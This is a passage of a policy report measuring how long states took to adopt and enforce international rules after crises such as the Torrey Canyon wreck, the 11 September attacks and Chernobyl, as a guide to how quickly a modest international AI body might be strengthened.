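# How long states took to strengthen international rules after crises, and how that compares with the pace of AI

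## What is counted as a lag, and from when

After a disaster, states often agree on new international rules or give an international body new powers, but how long this takes varies widely. On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. Exactly five months later, states meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna adopted two conventions, one on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping them deal with it. The first, the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, entered into force a month later.

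The timeline for tanker pollution was very different. The *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall on 18 March 1967 and spilled its crude oil. States adopted MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships, in November 1973. It was still not in force in 1978, when a new protocol absorbed it, according to *History of MARPOL* by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. The combined treaty took effect in October 1983, more than sixteen years after the wreck.

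The difference matters to people who want to found an international body for artificial intelligence (AI). Governments may be unwilling to give such a body much power at first, so one idea is to start with a modest version, which might collect incident reports and publish assessments, and strengthen it once a crisis has changed governments' minds. The plan depends on governments strengthening it soon enough. If AI changes a lot between the crisis and the new rule, the rule may fit systems that nobody uses any more, or a worse crisis may come first.

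The five-month figure for Chernobyl is the time states took to adopt a convention, while the sixteen-year figure for the tanker convention is the time until it entered into force. Measured the same way, the tanker convention took about sixteen times as long to adopt as the nuclear one and about thirty-three times as long to enter into force.

### Four intervals

In this report, a shock is the accident, attack, outbreak or discovery from whose date a lag is measured. Four intervals start on that date, and a hypothetical case shows how much they can differ in length. Suppose a dangerous virus escapes from a laboratory on 1 March 2030, and states respond with a treaty under which inspectors visit such laboratories.

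| Interval | The clock stops when | Date in the example | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to adoption | states agree on the final text | 1 March 2032 | 2 years |
| Time to entry into force | the rule first legally binds any state | 1 March 2035 | 5 years |
| Time to first use | someone carries out the first audit or inspection, or makes the first report, under the rule | 1 September 2036 | 6½ years |
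| Time to wide coverage | the rule binds most of the states that matter, and someone checks them | 1 March 2042 | 12 years |

A minister could truthfully say that the world acted in two years, and a critic could truthfully say that it took twelve.

For some rules, a long time to first use may mean that nothing went wrong. A duty to report accidents is used only when there is another accident, whereas inspectors can start work as soon as they have a budget and a legal basis. First use can come before a treaty enters into force, because some states apply it provisionally while they wait for the others.

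Time to wide coverage is the hardest of the four to measure, because someone has to decide which states matter. The natural measure is tonnage in shipping and reactors in nuclear safety. If twenty countries have dangerous laboratories, the treaty in the example covers most of those countries once the eleventh has joined and been inspected. But if two countries that stay outside own half of the laboratories, counting by laboratory gives a much later date, or none.

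### How states take on an obligation

Four international organisations recur in the history of such rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) develops standards for civil aviation, has 193 member states and is run by a Council elected from among them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has existed since 1958 and is responsible for more than fifty conventions and agreements on shipping. According to its *Conventions* page, it has no power to enforce them, and governments are responsible for doing so. The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates work on public health, and its assembly of member states can adopt binding health regulations.

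A new treaty is usually the slowest way to create an obligation. States negotiate and adopt a text, but adoption does not bind them. Each state must then ratify the treaty, which means formally consenting to its obligations, usually after its parliament approves. According to the United Nations glossary of treaty terms, this step gives governments time to win approval at home and pass the laws the treaty requires. States normally have no deadline for ratifying.

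Most treaties also have an entry-into-force threshold, the number or kind of ratifications needed before the treaty binds anyone. The United Nations handbook on the final clauses of treaties gives examples ranging from two states, for a 1956 convention on slavery, to sixty, for the statute of the International Criminal Court. A waiting period, generally between thirty days and twelve months, follows the last necessary ratification. A conference adopted the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* in May 1969, but it did not enter into force until January 1980.

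Some thresholds single out particular states. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 parties, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, is still not in force because it needs all 44 of the states that it lists by name. Such conditions bring in the states on which a rule most depends, but according to the United Nations handbook they also normally delay entry into force. Diallo (2014), in *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds*, suggests that negotiators accept the delay where they fear free riders, meaning states that benefit from others' efforts without contributing. Only one of the 21 human rights treaties in Diallo's sample had such a demanding threshold. The study is an undergraduate paper that uses a rough two-category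 coding, so its evidence supports the idea but is not conclusive.

Opt-out rules remove the wait for ratifications. Under the early shipping conventions, an amendment took effect only after a share of the parties, usually two thirds, had accepted it. The number of acceptances needed therefore rises as more states join, from ten when a convention has fifteen parties to sixty when it has ninety. States adopted amendments to the 1960 convention on safety of life at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, and IMO reports that none received enough acceptances. The 1974 version of the convention treats silence as consent, a rule known as tacit acceptance. For most of the technical annexes, states count as having accepted an amendment after two years, or after as little as one if IMO's safety committee so decides. The amendment is blocked if more than a third of the parties object, or if parties with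 half of the world's merchant tonnage do. Amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months.

The effect of an objection varies by treaty. In the shipping case, enough objections block the amendment for everybody. Under WHO's health regulations, a change doesn't bind a state that rejects it in time, but it binds the rest. Under a 1958 agreement on motor vehicle parts, an amendment fails if even one state applying the regulation in question objects within three months. If none objects, the amendment takes effect two months later, so it can go from circulation to law in five months, which is very fast. But states must still negotiate and adopt the text under any of these procedures, and they can use an opt-out rule only if they wrote one into an earlier treaty. Some governments also object simply because their constitutions require a vote in parliament, which brings back the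 ratification delay.

Third, the governing council of an existing body can decide the matter under powers it already has. ICAO's Council, for example, can adopt new aviation standards by a two-thirds vote. Member states have already promised, in ICAO's founding convention, to comply with such standards and to notify ICAO where their own practice differs. This route requires neither a diplomatic conference nor ratification, but it works only for matters the body's members have authorised it to handle.

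To widen a mandate beyond what the founding text allows, members usually have to amend that text, and the amendment takes effect only after enough of them ratify it. The United Nations' *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization* include one that states adopted in November 1993 and that entered into force in November 2002. The United Nations' *Amendments to articles 24 and 25 of the Constitution* of WHO took from May 1998 to September 2005. ICAO's members signed two amendments in October 2016 that each needed 128 ratifications, and ICAO received the last of them, from Ecuador, on 12 June 2026. None of these changes was prompted by a crisis. They added a few seats to governing or technical bodies, so they are evidence of how slowly the procedure runs without urgency, and members alarmed by a crisis might well move faster. Even so, anyone drafting the charter of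 a modest AI body has reason to write the amendment clause carefully, because it determines which routes to change will be open later.

The UN Security Council can act faster than any of these bodies. If it finds a threat to international peace, the UN Charter lets it impose a binding duty on every UN member with nine of its fifteen votes, provided none of the five permanent members vetoes. Such a resolution can enter into force on the day it is adopted, because it needs no negotiation among all the states concerned, no ratification and no minimum number of parties. A veto can block it, however, and would be the greatest obstacle on subjects over which the permanent members compete. Governments must still pass laws and train officials, so a resolution may do little to shorten the time to wide coverage.

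Finally, soft law consists of agreed standards that are not legally binding and that take effect through national law or pressure from other governments. States often call a text a "declaration" to show that they are not creating legal duties, according to the United Nations glossary, and a memorandum of understanding needs no ratification. Soft law has no formal steps after adoption, but most of the work often remains, since each government has to turn the standard into its own rules and can do so late or in a weaker form. Such a standard never formally enters into force, and the nearest equivalent is the day the first member puts it into national law.

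### Where the counting goes wrong

Work on a rule often begins before the shock that is credited with producing it. Suppose that in the laboratory example an expert group had circulated a draft treaty in March 2026, four years before the leak. Adoption would then have taken two years from the leak and six from the draft. The shorter figure is the time frightened governments need to finish work already under way, while the longer one is closer to the time the whole task takes. The shorter figure is a fair guide to a future AI crisis only if someone has already written a draft when the crisis begins.

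When there were several shocks, the length of the lag also depends on which one it is measured from. The 1978 protocol to MARPOL followed a run of tanker accidents in 1976 and 1977. It entered into force about seven years after those accidents, but more than sixteen years after the *Torrey Canyon* spill. The least bad practice is to measure every lag from the shock that first put the problem before governments, and to give any other plausible starting date next to it.

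Rules that have not yet entered into force are also hard to count. The i-law entry for the *1971 (Tanks) Amendments to the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution*, a set of rules on oil tankers that states adopted in October 1971, lists them as not yet in force. MARPOL has long since superseded them, and they will probably never take effect. Statisticians call such a lag censored, meaning that its minimum length is known but its final length is not. Leaving these cases out makes states look quicker than they are. Suppose three of five rules entered into force after one, two and three years, while two are still waiting after ten. The average for the finished three is two years. Counting the other two at ten years each raises the average to 5.2 years, and that is a minimum. The median, three years, is safer because it stays the same however long the last two take. Listed individually,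 each unfinished rule should be recorded as "more than ten years".

The last problem is that a list of lags includes only shocks that led to a rule. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 alarmed people in many countries but produced no treaty, so it has no time to adoption and is left off the list. This problem is harder to fix because nobody keeps a full register of crises after which states did nothing, and it is unclear what would belong in one.

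This changes the question that a set of lags can answer. The lags say how long states took, given that they acted. Somebody planning for a future crisis wants to know how likely a rule is within, say, five years of it, and that requires one more number:

chance of a rule within five years = chance of any rule at all × chance that the lag is five years or less, if there is a rule

Suppose one shock in four leads to a rule, and half of those rules arrive within five years. The chance that a shock leads to a rule within five years is then one in eight. Counting only the shocks that led to rules would give one in two.

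## Aviation and port security after 11 September 2001

Three international organisations responded to the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 by placing new obligations on states, and each used a different legal route. ICAO's Council started a programme of airport security audits under powers it already had. The UN Security Council passed a binding resolution, and governments meeting at IMO adopted a security code for ships and ports as an opt-out amendment. All three were responding to the same attacks, so the differences in how long they took must have another cause, and the legal route is the obvious candidate.

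### From the attacks to the first audit

The hijackers had used airliners as weapons, so much of the work fell to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). ICAO reports that its Assembly, in which every member state has a seat, met from 25 September to 5 October 2001. States adopted Resolution A33-1, a declaration on the misuse of civil aircraft "as weapons of destruction". The Assembly directed the Council and the Secretary General only to consider an audit programme, and told the Council to call a conference of ministers as early as possible.

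ICAO's panel of security experts met from 5 to 9 November to prepare the conference. On 7 December the Council adopted new security standards as an amendment to Annex 17, the part of ICAO's rules that deals with security. The standards applied from 1 July 2002.

Representatives of 154 states attended the ministerial conference in Montreal on 19 and 20 February 2002. The ministers endorsed a plan for ICAO to audit the security of every member state and set 14 June as the deadline for completing the plan, according to Agence Europe's *EU insists on how it sees coordination of safety measures* (2002). The Council adopted the Aviation Security Plan of Action that June, according to ICAO's history of the programme. ICAO set up an audit unit in July, and its auditors made their first visit, to Entebbe airport in Uganda, in November and December 2002. The visit began fourteen months after the attacks,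 slightly earlier than the 2003 start that the trade journalist Monica Dobie had reported after the conference.

### How an audit worked

Annex 17 set security standards for states well before 2001, and ICAO had assessed compliance through "technical evaluations" in states that volunteered. These evaluations revealed a significant shortfall in compliance worldwide. ICAO therefore knew about the problem before the attacks, but it had no programme for checking states that did not volunteer. The new audits were to cover all members at regular intervals.

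The audits were called mandatory, but auditors could not visit a state until it had signed an agreement, which ICAO sent four to six months beforehand. In 2004 the draft resolution before the Assembly still only urged states to sign. Some governments were reluctant to open their systems to outsiders even though they had endorsed the plan, according to Swissinfo's *Aviation ministers take steps to improve airline security*. Urs Haldimann, the Swiss official who chaired the Montreal talks, told Swissinfo that in principle states could no longer withdraw, but that some of them now faced huge investments. The reluctance seems to have had little effect on the timetable, and by July 2004 ICAO was reporting a high level of cooperation.

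ICAO (2004) described the audit procedure in a progress report to its Assembly. The state first filled in a questionnaire about its laws and procedures. A team of four then spent about eight days in the country and examined the national authority and the security measures at an airport. More than nine in ten states would have one airport audited in the first round, while those with the most traffic could have up to three. In China, for example, the team went to Beijing, Xi'an and Kunming. The auditors briefed officials before leaving, and ICAO sent a written report within 60 days. The state then had another 60 days to submit a plan for correcting the faults. Staff from ICAO's regional offices normally came back in the second year after the audit to check whether the state had carried out its plan.

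ICAO also needed auditors. It trained security experts, some on loan from governments, and tested them in written and oral examinations. By the end of July 2004 it had certified 128 people from 63 states.

Only the audited state received the report. ICAO told the other members which countries and airports its teams had visited, so that one government could ask another for its results, but it published findings only in aggregate. A public list of weak points at named airports would have been useful to an attacker, and secrecy probably also made it easier for governments to accept the audits. But it meant that passengers and the press could not put pressure on a government that had done badly, and that nobody outside could check ICAO's summaries against the reports.

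The plan was expected to cost about $17 million in its first two years, with more than $15 million coming from new contributions, according to UN News' *UN civil aviation organization to develop new global airport security regime*. Dobie puts the minimum at $17.1 million, of which $15.7 million, or about 92 per cent, was to come from voluntary pledges. Relying on pledges allowed ICAO to start without waiting for its next regular budget, but it made the programme's funding uncertain. In July 2004 ICAO still did not have enough money for the whole first round of audits, and because its finances were poor it had left the audits out of its regular budget for 2005 to 2007.

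### Why ICAO could move quickly

ICAO needed no new treaty for its audits. It only had to sign agreements with individual states, and it could audit some states while still signing agreements with others.

It also had a model to copy. In January 1999, responding to widespread concern about how well states supervised aviation safety, ICAO had launched regular, mandatory audits of that supervision. The security programme kept the safety programme's principles, such as auditing every state and publishing the method, and added confidentiality. By 2001 states had therefore already accepted that ICAO could audit all of them, which the ministers in Montreal would otherwise have had to settle in two days. The schedule was still tight. On the eve of the conference, David Learmount reported in *Flight International* that ICAO had about ten months to recruit experts and devise a way of certifying them.

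The response was fast partly because of lucky timing. ICAO's Assembly meets every three years, and according to Stimpson's *Meeting the Global Challenges* (2004), the session that began two weeks after the attacks was a regular one. If the attacks had happened a year later, the next regular session would have been two years away, though the Council could still have acted or called a special session.

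The first security audit took place fourteen months after the attacks, but almost four years after the safety audits were launched. In those fourteen months, the organisation extended a method it already used to a related subject. A new AI body with no auditors and no standards to audit against should not expect to move as quickly.

### What the auditors found

The first round of ICAO's security audits ran until the end of 2007. Auditors visited 181 member states but could not visit nine others because of United Nations security restrictions, according to ICAO's *The First Cycle of USAP Audits and Follow up Visits*.

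ICAO (2007) found in its audits of 162 states that 54 per cent needed major improvements in oversight and enforcement, meaning the government's ability to inspect airports and make them correct faults. Another 35 per cent needed minor improvements and 11 per cent needed none. The responsible authority often had too few staff and too little power to enforce the rules. At the airports, auditors commonly found weak control of access to restricted areas, gaps in cargo security, and outdated security programmes.

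The ICAO Council adopted an amendment to its security standards in December 2001, less than three months after the attacks, and it applied from July 2002. Two years later, a number of governments still could not carry it out. ICAO noted in 2004 that several of the areas in which states were struggling involved changes made by the amendment.

Follow-up visits showed progress. In the first 74 states for which ICAO compared the initial audit with the follow-up, the share of national-level results with no recommendation for improvement rose from 31 to 55 per cent, and the share calling for major improvement fell from 18 to 7 per cent. These figures probably overstate the programme's success somewhat. ICAO did not make follow-up visits to some states that had sent no plan or had made too little progress with it, so the worst performers are likely to be missing. Many governments were also spending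 more on security after the attacks anyway, and there is no comparison group of unaudited states to show how much the audits added.

### The Security Council's resolution

The Security Council was far quicker. It unanimously adopted Resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks, in a meeting that lasted three minutes. The resolution bound every UN member at once. States had to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze the assets of people who commit terrorist acts, deny them safe haven and control their borders effectively. The Council also set up a committee of all its members to monitor compliance, and called on states to report to it within 90 days, by 27 December 2001. The United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001) includes the full text.

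Resolution 1373 passed quickly partly because its drafters, whose sponsors wanted a fast vote, did not define terrorism. Attempts to define it had held up negotiations on a general convention against terrorism, according to *Security Council Resolution 1373, the Counter-Terrorism Committee, and the Fight Against Terrorism* (2003). Leaving out a definition let states agree on measures against terrorists without agreeing on who counted as one. The article also quotes the lawyer Paul Szasz, who observed that the Council had previously used its binding powers to order all states to act only when it was disciplining a particular country. The fastest route was therefore available partly because the Council's members were willing, in the weeks after the attacks, to use these powers in a new way.

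By 1 April 2003 only São Tomé and Príncipe, Swaziland and Vanuatu had not submitted a report, and even Iraq and North Korea had done so. But these reports were governments' own accounts of what they had done, and the committee reviewed them only on paper. It was April 2003 before the committee began to discuss whether it needed a way to find out what states were actually doing. By then ICAO's auditors had been visiting airports for about five months.

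### The ship and port security code

The maritime response took longest to become law. There was no international framework for the security of ships and ports, so IMO's committees had to write one. This took just over a year, according to *IMO Adopts Comprehensive Maritime Security Measures* (2002), by the ship insurer Steamship Mutual. On 12 December 2002 a conference of 108 governments adopted the International Ship and Port Facility Security (ISPS) Code.

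Under the code, each government assesses the risks at its ports. Ports and ships must then appoint security officers and draw up security plans, which the government approves. A ship that passes inspection receives a certificate. Officials in a foreign port can detain or expel a ship if they have reason to believe it does not comply.

The conference added the code to the 1974 convention on safety of life at sea, which allowed it to use that convention's opt-out procedure. Governments had until 1 January 2004 to object, and the code would enter into force automatically six months later unless enough of them did, according to the Australian Government's *National Interest Analysis* (2003). It did so on 1 July 2004, when the convention had 148 parties and covered 98.4 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage, according to UN News' *Strict new UN-sponsored maritime anti-terrorism measures come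 into force* (2004). An ordinary treaty would have covered far less tonnage on its first day.

Governments had a commercial reason not to object. According to the Australian analysis, shipping companies might avoid ports that did not comply, because ships coming from them could be delayed or turned away at their next stop. Staying out looked worse to Australia than joining, even though it needed a new law and expected its maritime industry to spend up to $313 million at first and up to $96 million a year afterwards.

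Many ports left the work late. On 11 June 2004, less than three weeks before the 1 July deadline, the 38 governments that had reported to IMO had approved security plans for 654 of their 6,114 port facilities, or about 11 per cent (Marine Link, *IMO Provides ISPS Code implementation Status*, 2004). On 1 July governments reported approved plans for 69 per cent of port facilities and 86 per cent of ships, but they had issued only 56 per cent of the ship certificates (Marine Link, 2004). The June and July figures do not cover the same countries, so the real increase may have been smaller. IMO had warned governments before the deadline that officials might approve plans hastily, without checking that they met the standard. By September the figure for port facilities had reached 89.5 per cent, but only half of the 30 African countries concerned had reported any approved ship plans (ICC, *IMB says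 security threats remain, despite new safety measures*, 2004).

Governments reported all these numbers themselves. Unlike ICAO, IMO could not send auditors to verify them, because its audits of member states became mandatory only in 2016.

### How much of the difference was due to the legal route

The table gives each lag from 11 September 2001.

| Response | Adoption | Entry into force | First use | Wide coverage |
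|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1373 | 17 days | 17 days | 3½ months (first reports due) | All UN members bound at 17 days; all but three had reported within 19 months, with checks on paper only |
| ICAO's new security standards | 3 months | 9½ months | 14 months (first audit) | As for the audits below |
| ICAO's security audits | 9 months | No treaty; each state signed an agreement | 14 months | About 4 years for half the members, just over 6 years for 181 of them |
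| Ship and port security code | 15 months | Almost 34 months | From 34 months (port inspections possible) | About 3 years, on governments' own figures |

The wait between adoption and legal force is a fairer test of the legal route than the time to adoption, because the text was finished and only the procedure remained. The time to adoption also depended on how much each body had to write. ICAO was amending existing standards, while IMO was starting almost from nothing. Resolution 1373 took effect immediately. ICAO's new standards took almost seven months to come into force after adoption, and the maritime code took almost nineteen, close to the shortest period the shipping convention allowed. The procedure therefore accounts for more than half of the 34 months the code took to become binding.

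A faster procedure would not necessarily have made ports safer sooner. So many ports were unprepared in June 2004 that an earlier deadline might only have put more of them in breach, or produced more plans that nobody had checked properly. Governments also used the wait to pass laws, and companies used it to train staff.

### Which interval took "about a year"

The response to the attacks took about a year if measured to the adoption of ICAO's audit plan (nine months) or to its first use (fourteen months), but wide coverage took much longer. After fourteen months, ICAO's auditors had gone to only one country. By the end of July 2004, almost three years after the attacks, they had audited 45 of 188 member states. These included China but not the United States, Britain, France, Germany or Japan, so the audited share would have been even lower if weighted by air traffic.

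ICAO planned to finish 60 audits by the end of 2004 and 40 more each year after that. On that schedule it passed the halfway mark late in 2005, and it completed nearly all the rest by the end of 2007. Correcting the faults that the audits found took longer. ICAO's staff made the last of their 172 follow-up visits in 2009, eight years after the attacks, and states still had substantial work to do before they would comply with all the standards of Annex 17. A second round of audits, from January 2008 to June 2013, covered 177 states, according to ICAO's *The Second Cycle of USAP Audits*. ICAO did not audit some countries this time because their earlier results suggested that they needed help first.

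## Nuclear accident rules after Chernobyl

After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, states adopted conventions on notification and emergency assistance within five months, and both were in force within ten months. States took more than eight years to adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power plants, which entered into force only in October 1996. The two efforts followed the same accident and involved the same organisation and most of the same governments, but they differed in how much of the work governments had already done and how much the new rules would demand of them.

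### Guidelines but no treaty after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped as steam while the control room's instruments showed the valve as closed, and part of the reactor core melted. The release of radioactivity was small and had no radiological consequences in other countries.

Stephen Burns, then a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reviewed the legal effects of the major reactor accidents in *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 101* (2018), published by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. He found that the Three Mile Island accident led to no treaty but encouraged governments to share information. The kind of valve that stuck at the Pennsylvania plant had already stuck at plants in Ohio and Switzerland, but the operators in Pennsylvania did not know about either case. In 1981 the OECD countries, most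 of them rich democracies, approved a common system for reporting such incidents. Work on it had begun the year before the accident. The IAEA extended the system to its own members with nuclear power in 1983.

The United States wanted more than this and in 1981 proposed conventions on notification and assistance. The US delegate recalled that other governments were not ready, according to the meeting record attached to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). In February 1982 the IAEA's Board of Governors, its executive body, asked for a study instead, and groups of experts then wrote two sets of guidelines.

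The IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) set out terms on which one country might send help to another, such as who would direct the foreign team, pay for it and be liable for any damage it did. The agency's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) covered warnings to neighbouring countries. Both were voluntary models for agreements between governments, and they appeared almost five and almost six years after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

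Soviet experts attended the 1982 meeting that recommended writing guidelines and the May 1984 meeting that drafted the second set. So less than two years before Chernobyl, the Soviet Union had helped to write down what a government should tell its neighbours after a nuclear accident. Yet monitors in Sweden detected the radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government told other countries about the accident.

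### From the explosion to a treaty in five months

In a televised address on 14 May 1986, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accused Western governments of exploiting the accident. But he also said his country was open to stronger international arrangements for notification, assistance and plant safety, which removed the most obvious obstacle to a treaty. On 21 May, the IAEA's Board decided to convene government experts to draft two agreements.

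Experts from 62 countries negotiated two texts in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August. The IAEA's Board forwarded them on 22 September, and a special session of the agency's General Conference, in which every member has a seat, adopted both four days later. The negotiation took less than four of the twenty-two weeks between the accident and adoption. The rest was spent calling meetings, preparing for them and getting the texts approved.

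The experts could work so quickly because the IAEA's secretariat gave them drafts and the guidelines supplied much of the content. Under the 1985 guidelines, an accident was reportable if a release had crossed or might cross a border and could be "of radiological safety significance". The notification convention uses the same phrase to define the accidents it covers. Both texts list much the same information for a government to pass on, including the time and nature of the accident, the characteristics of the release, the weather data needed to forecast its spread and the protective measures taken. The assistance convention repeats many of the 1984 terms on directing foreign teams, reimbursing their costs and protecting them from lawsuits.

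Without the existing guidelines, the experts would probably have needed much more than one summer. But the guidelines alone were not enough, since both sets had been available for more than a year without leading to a treaty. Because this work began before Chernobyl, the time can also be counted from Three Mile Island, the accident that first put the problem before governments. Counted that way, the two conventions took seven and a half years to adopt.

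Each convention needed the consent of only three states and took effect thirty days after the third state consented. A state could consent by signing, without a separate ratification. The notification convention entered into force on 27 October 1986, so three states must have consented within about a day of its adoption. The assistance convention took until 26 February 1987, perhaps because it covered costs and legal immunities, on which several governments had reservations.

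Argentina's expert objected to these terms. He worried that so few states could bring the convention into force, and thought governments might hesitate to sign if a signature alone could bind them. A low threshold makes a convention take effect sooner but doesn't bring in more states, so the one-month wait shows only that three governments acted quickly.

States could also declare that they would apply the texts provisionally before entry into force. The chairman of the expert meeting, the Dutch ambassador van Gorkom, reported in August that several countries were willing to give prompt warning of a release even before the convention was in force.

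### What the negotiators left out

Governments reached agreement partly by setting aside difficult matters, the largest of which was the safety of the plants themselves. Burns explains in the NEA article that a debate about safety standards could have turned into an argument over the defects of Soviet reactors and ended in stalemate, whereas notification and assistance were easy to agree on.

Nuclear weapons were the hardest question in the talks. Most delegations wanted a duty to report any accident that could spread radiation abroad, whatever its source. The United States opposed this on national security grounds and argued that weapons accidents were not a significant enough hazard to the public. India's expert replied that if such accidents were so unlikely, the nuclear powers would have almost nothing to report and no reason to object.

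The dispute lasted until the final day, when the chairman secured agreement on an extra article saying that states "may notify" others of accidents the convention does not otherwise cover. According to the IAEA record, the American expert had instructions until the day before to reject even an implicit reference to weapons. The Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and China indicated that they would report such accidents voluntarily. The binding duty to notify does cover military reactors, because the convention applies to any reactor "wherever located". Australia's expert called this mixture of civil and military obligations unique.

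The experts also left the trigger for a warning vague. They set no level of radiation at which a release becomes significant for another country, and they left the first judgement to the government that had the accident. Switzerland had proposed a clearer test, under which a state would have to warn others whenever it took measures to protect its own people from radiation. The lawyer Carlton Stoiber, whom Burns quotes, complained of "weasel words" that let each state decide what to do. The convention might not even have required the Soviet government to report Chernobyl.

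Liability was another gap. Luxembourg, which had a large foreign power station near its border, said it was very unlikely to sign the assistance convention because a country that caused an accident could bill its victims abroad for the help it sent them. In 1997, states adopted a convention on extra funds for victims of nuclear accidents, but it did not enter into force until April 2015, almost 29 years after Chernobyl.

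### Why plant safety took eight years

Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the Board that national governments had to remain responsible for nuclear safety because only they could pass and enforce laws. He was speaking on the day the Board commissioned the two conventions that were completed quickly. Blix thought states might accept minimum standards, but he was not suggesting safety inspections modelled on the IAEA's checks for weapons material.

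A duty to notify requires little of a government until an accident happens. The government has to name an office that can be reached at all hours and, after an accident, share information that other countries may soon measure for themselves. Safety obligations apply to every plant all the time. They affect how a country designs, licenses and staffs its reactors, and may force it to spend heavily or close some of them. In 1986, such obligations would have raised immediate questions about Soviet reactors, including the undamaged ones at Chernobyl, the last of which did not close until December 2000.

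Formal work therefore started late. Members of the European Community proposed a conference on nuclear safety in 1990, and it met in September 1991. Later that month the IAEA's General Conference asked for an outline of a possible convention. By then almost five and a half years had passed since the accident, about two thirds of the time states took to adopt the convention.

Chernobyl alone may not have been enough to produce the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Burns notes that German reunification and the break-up of the Soviet Union gave the idea new impetus. Governments were also worried about the older Soviet-designed reactors still running in several countries. In its letter in the U.S. Senate's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1995), the document that put the treaty before the Senate, the State Department said these reactors posed a greater safety risk than newer designs. It presented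 the convention as a complement to Western programmes to make them safer.

The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* took much longer to draft than the 1986 conventions. The IAEA Bulletin (1998) lists seven meetings of the expert group between May 1992 and early February 1994. The Board approved a draft that February, and a conference of more than 80 countries adopted the convention on 17 June 1994, two years and nine months after the General Conference had asked for an outline.

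### Peer review instead of inspection

The convention requires each country to have safety laws, a licensing system and a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. Countries must review their existing plants, make all reasonably practicable improvements urgently and plan to shut down any plant they cannot bring up to standard. But they can consider their energy needs and the economic effects when deciding when to shut a plant down. Most of the other duties are to take "appropriate steps". The text contains general principles, which the experts took from a recent IAEA document, and no detailed technical standards.

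The convention relies on peer review instead of inspections. The parties meet at least every three years, and before each meeting every party submits a report on how it has carried out each obligation. The other parties read the reports and can discuss them and ask for clarification at the meeting. The discussions are confidential, and the public receives only a summary that all the parties have approved.

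The convention was much easier to accept because no foreign inspector could enter a country's plants and no international body could order it to close one, though its government would have to explain itself to other governments. Countries with weak regulators could join and improve over time. The United States needed no new law to comply. The IAEA Bulletin also argues, on technical grounds, that writing detailed standards into the treaty might have frozen nuclear safety at the level of 1994.

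Critics called the convention toothless and compared it unfavourably with international standards for aviation and shipping. Its defenders replied that pressure from other regulators could persuade governments to improve. The convention relies on less evidence than ICAO's later airport audits, because its peer reviewers work from each government's own report. They can give useful advice on problems that a regulator reports honestly, but may miss any that it hides.

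The rules for entry into force were also stricter than in 1986. The convention needed 22 ratifications, including 17 from countries with at least one nuclear power reactor, followed by a 90-day wait. By 13 April 1995, 57 countries had signed but only three had ratified, according to the U.S. Senate document. Under the 1986 terms, those three ratifications would have brought the convention into force by mid-May 1995. It entered into force seventeen months later, on 24 October 1996. The stricter rules delayed the convention, but it started with most of the countries whose reactors it was meant to make safer.

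### How far each convention had reached

The intervals in the table run from the explosion at Chernobyl.

| Convention | Adoption | Entry into force | First use | Wide coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early notification | 5 months | 6 months | Not formally invoked by 1998 | 80 parties after 12 years |
| Emergency assistance | 5 months | 10 months | Within 20 months | 75 parties after 12 years |
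| Nuclear safety | Almost 8 years 2 months | 10½ years | 13 years (first review meeting) | 13 years, with checks on paper only |

The assistance convention was first used in 1987, after a radiological accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia. The IAEA and several countries sent help. By 1998, no government had formally invoked the notification convention, although governments had asked the IAEA to pass on information about a few events, such as an incident at a plant near St Petersburg in 1991. The IAEA's emergency centre, on which both conventions depend, did not formally begin operating until 1989.

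Most countries with an operating reactor joined the safety convention fairly soon after it entered into force. In May 1998, 27 of them were among its 46 parties and only four had not joined, according to the IAEA Bulletin. The review of the parties' reports was due to begin in April 1999. By 2026 the safety convention had 98 parties, according to the NEA's list, and the IAEA's notification convention had 136. Iran, which has an operating nuclear plant, has joined the notification convention but not the safety convention.

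### An action plan and a declaration after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the fuel in three reactors overheated. Japan contacted the IAEA about an hour and a half after the earthquake, as the notification convention was meant to ensure. On 22 September, just over six months later, all 151 members of the IAEA endorsed an action plan. Its twelve points included safety assessments of existing plants, stronger peer reviews and a review of the IAEA's safety standards, but the plan created no legal duties.

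Some governments wanted binding changes. In June 2011 Russia proposed amending the notification convention to require states to report specified information within 24 hours, which would have made the 1986 text somewhat less vague. Too few parties supported holding a conference to discuss the proposal.

Switzerland focused on the safety convention and first proposed outside reviews of regulators and plants, publication of the results and an end to confidential debates. These changes would have removed much of what had made peer review acceptable to governments in 1994. In August 2012 the parties referred the Swiss and Russian proposals to a working group, which mainly produced revisions to guidance documents.

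Switzerland then proposed a narrower amendment that would have required countries to design new plants to avoid releases causing long-term contamination outside the site, and to apply the same objective when choosing improvements to existing plants. In spring 2014, the necessary two-thirds majority voted to send the proposal to a diplomatic conference, with only Canada and the United States against.

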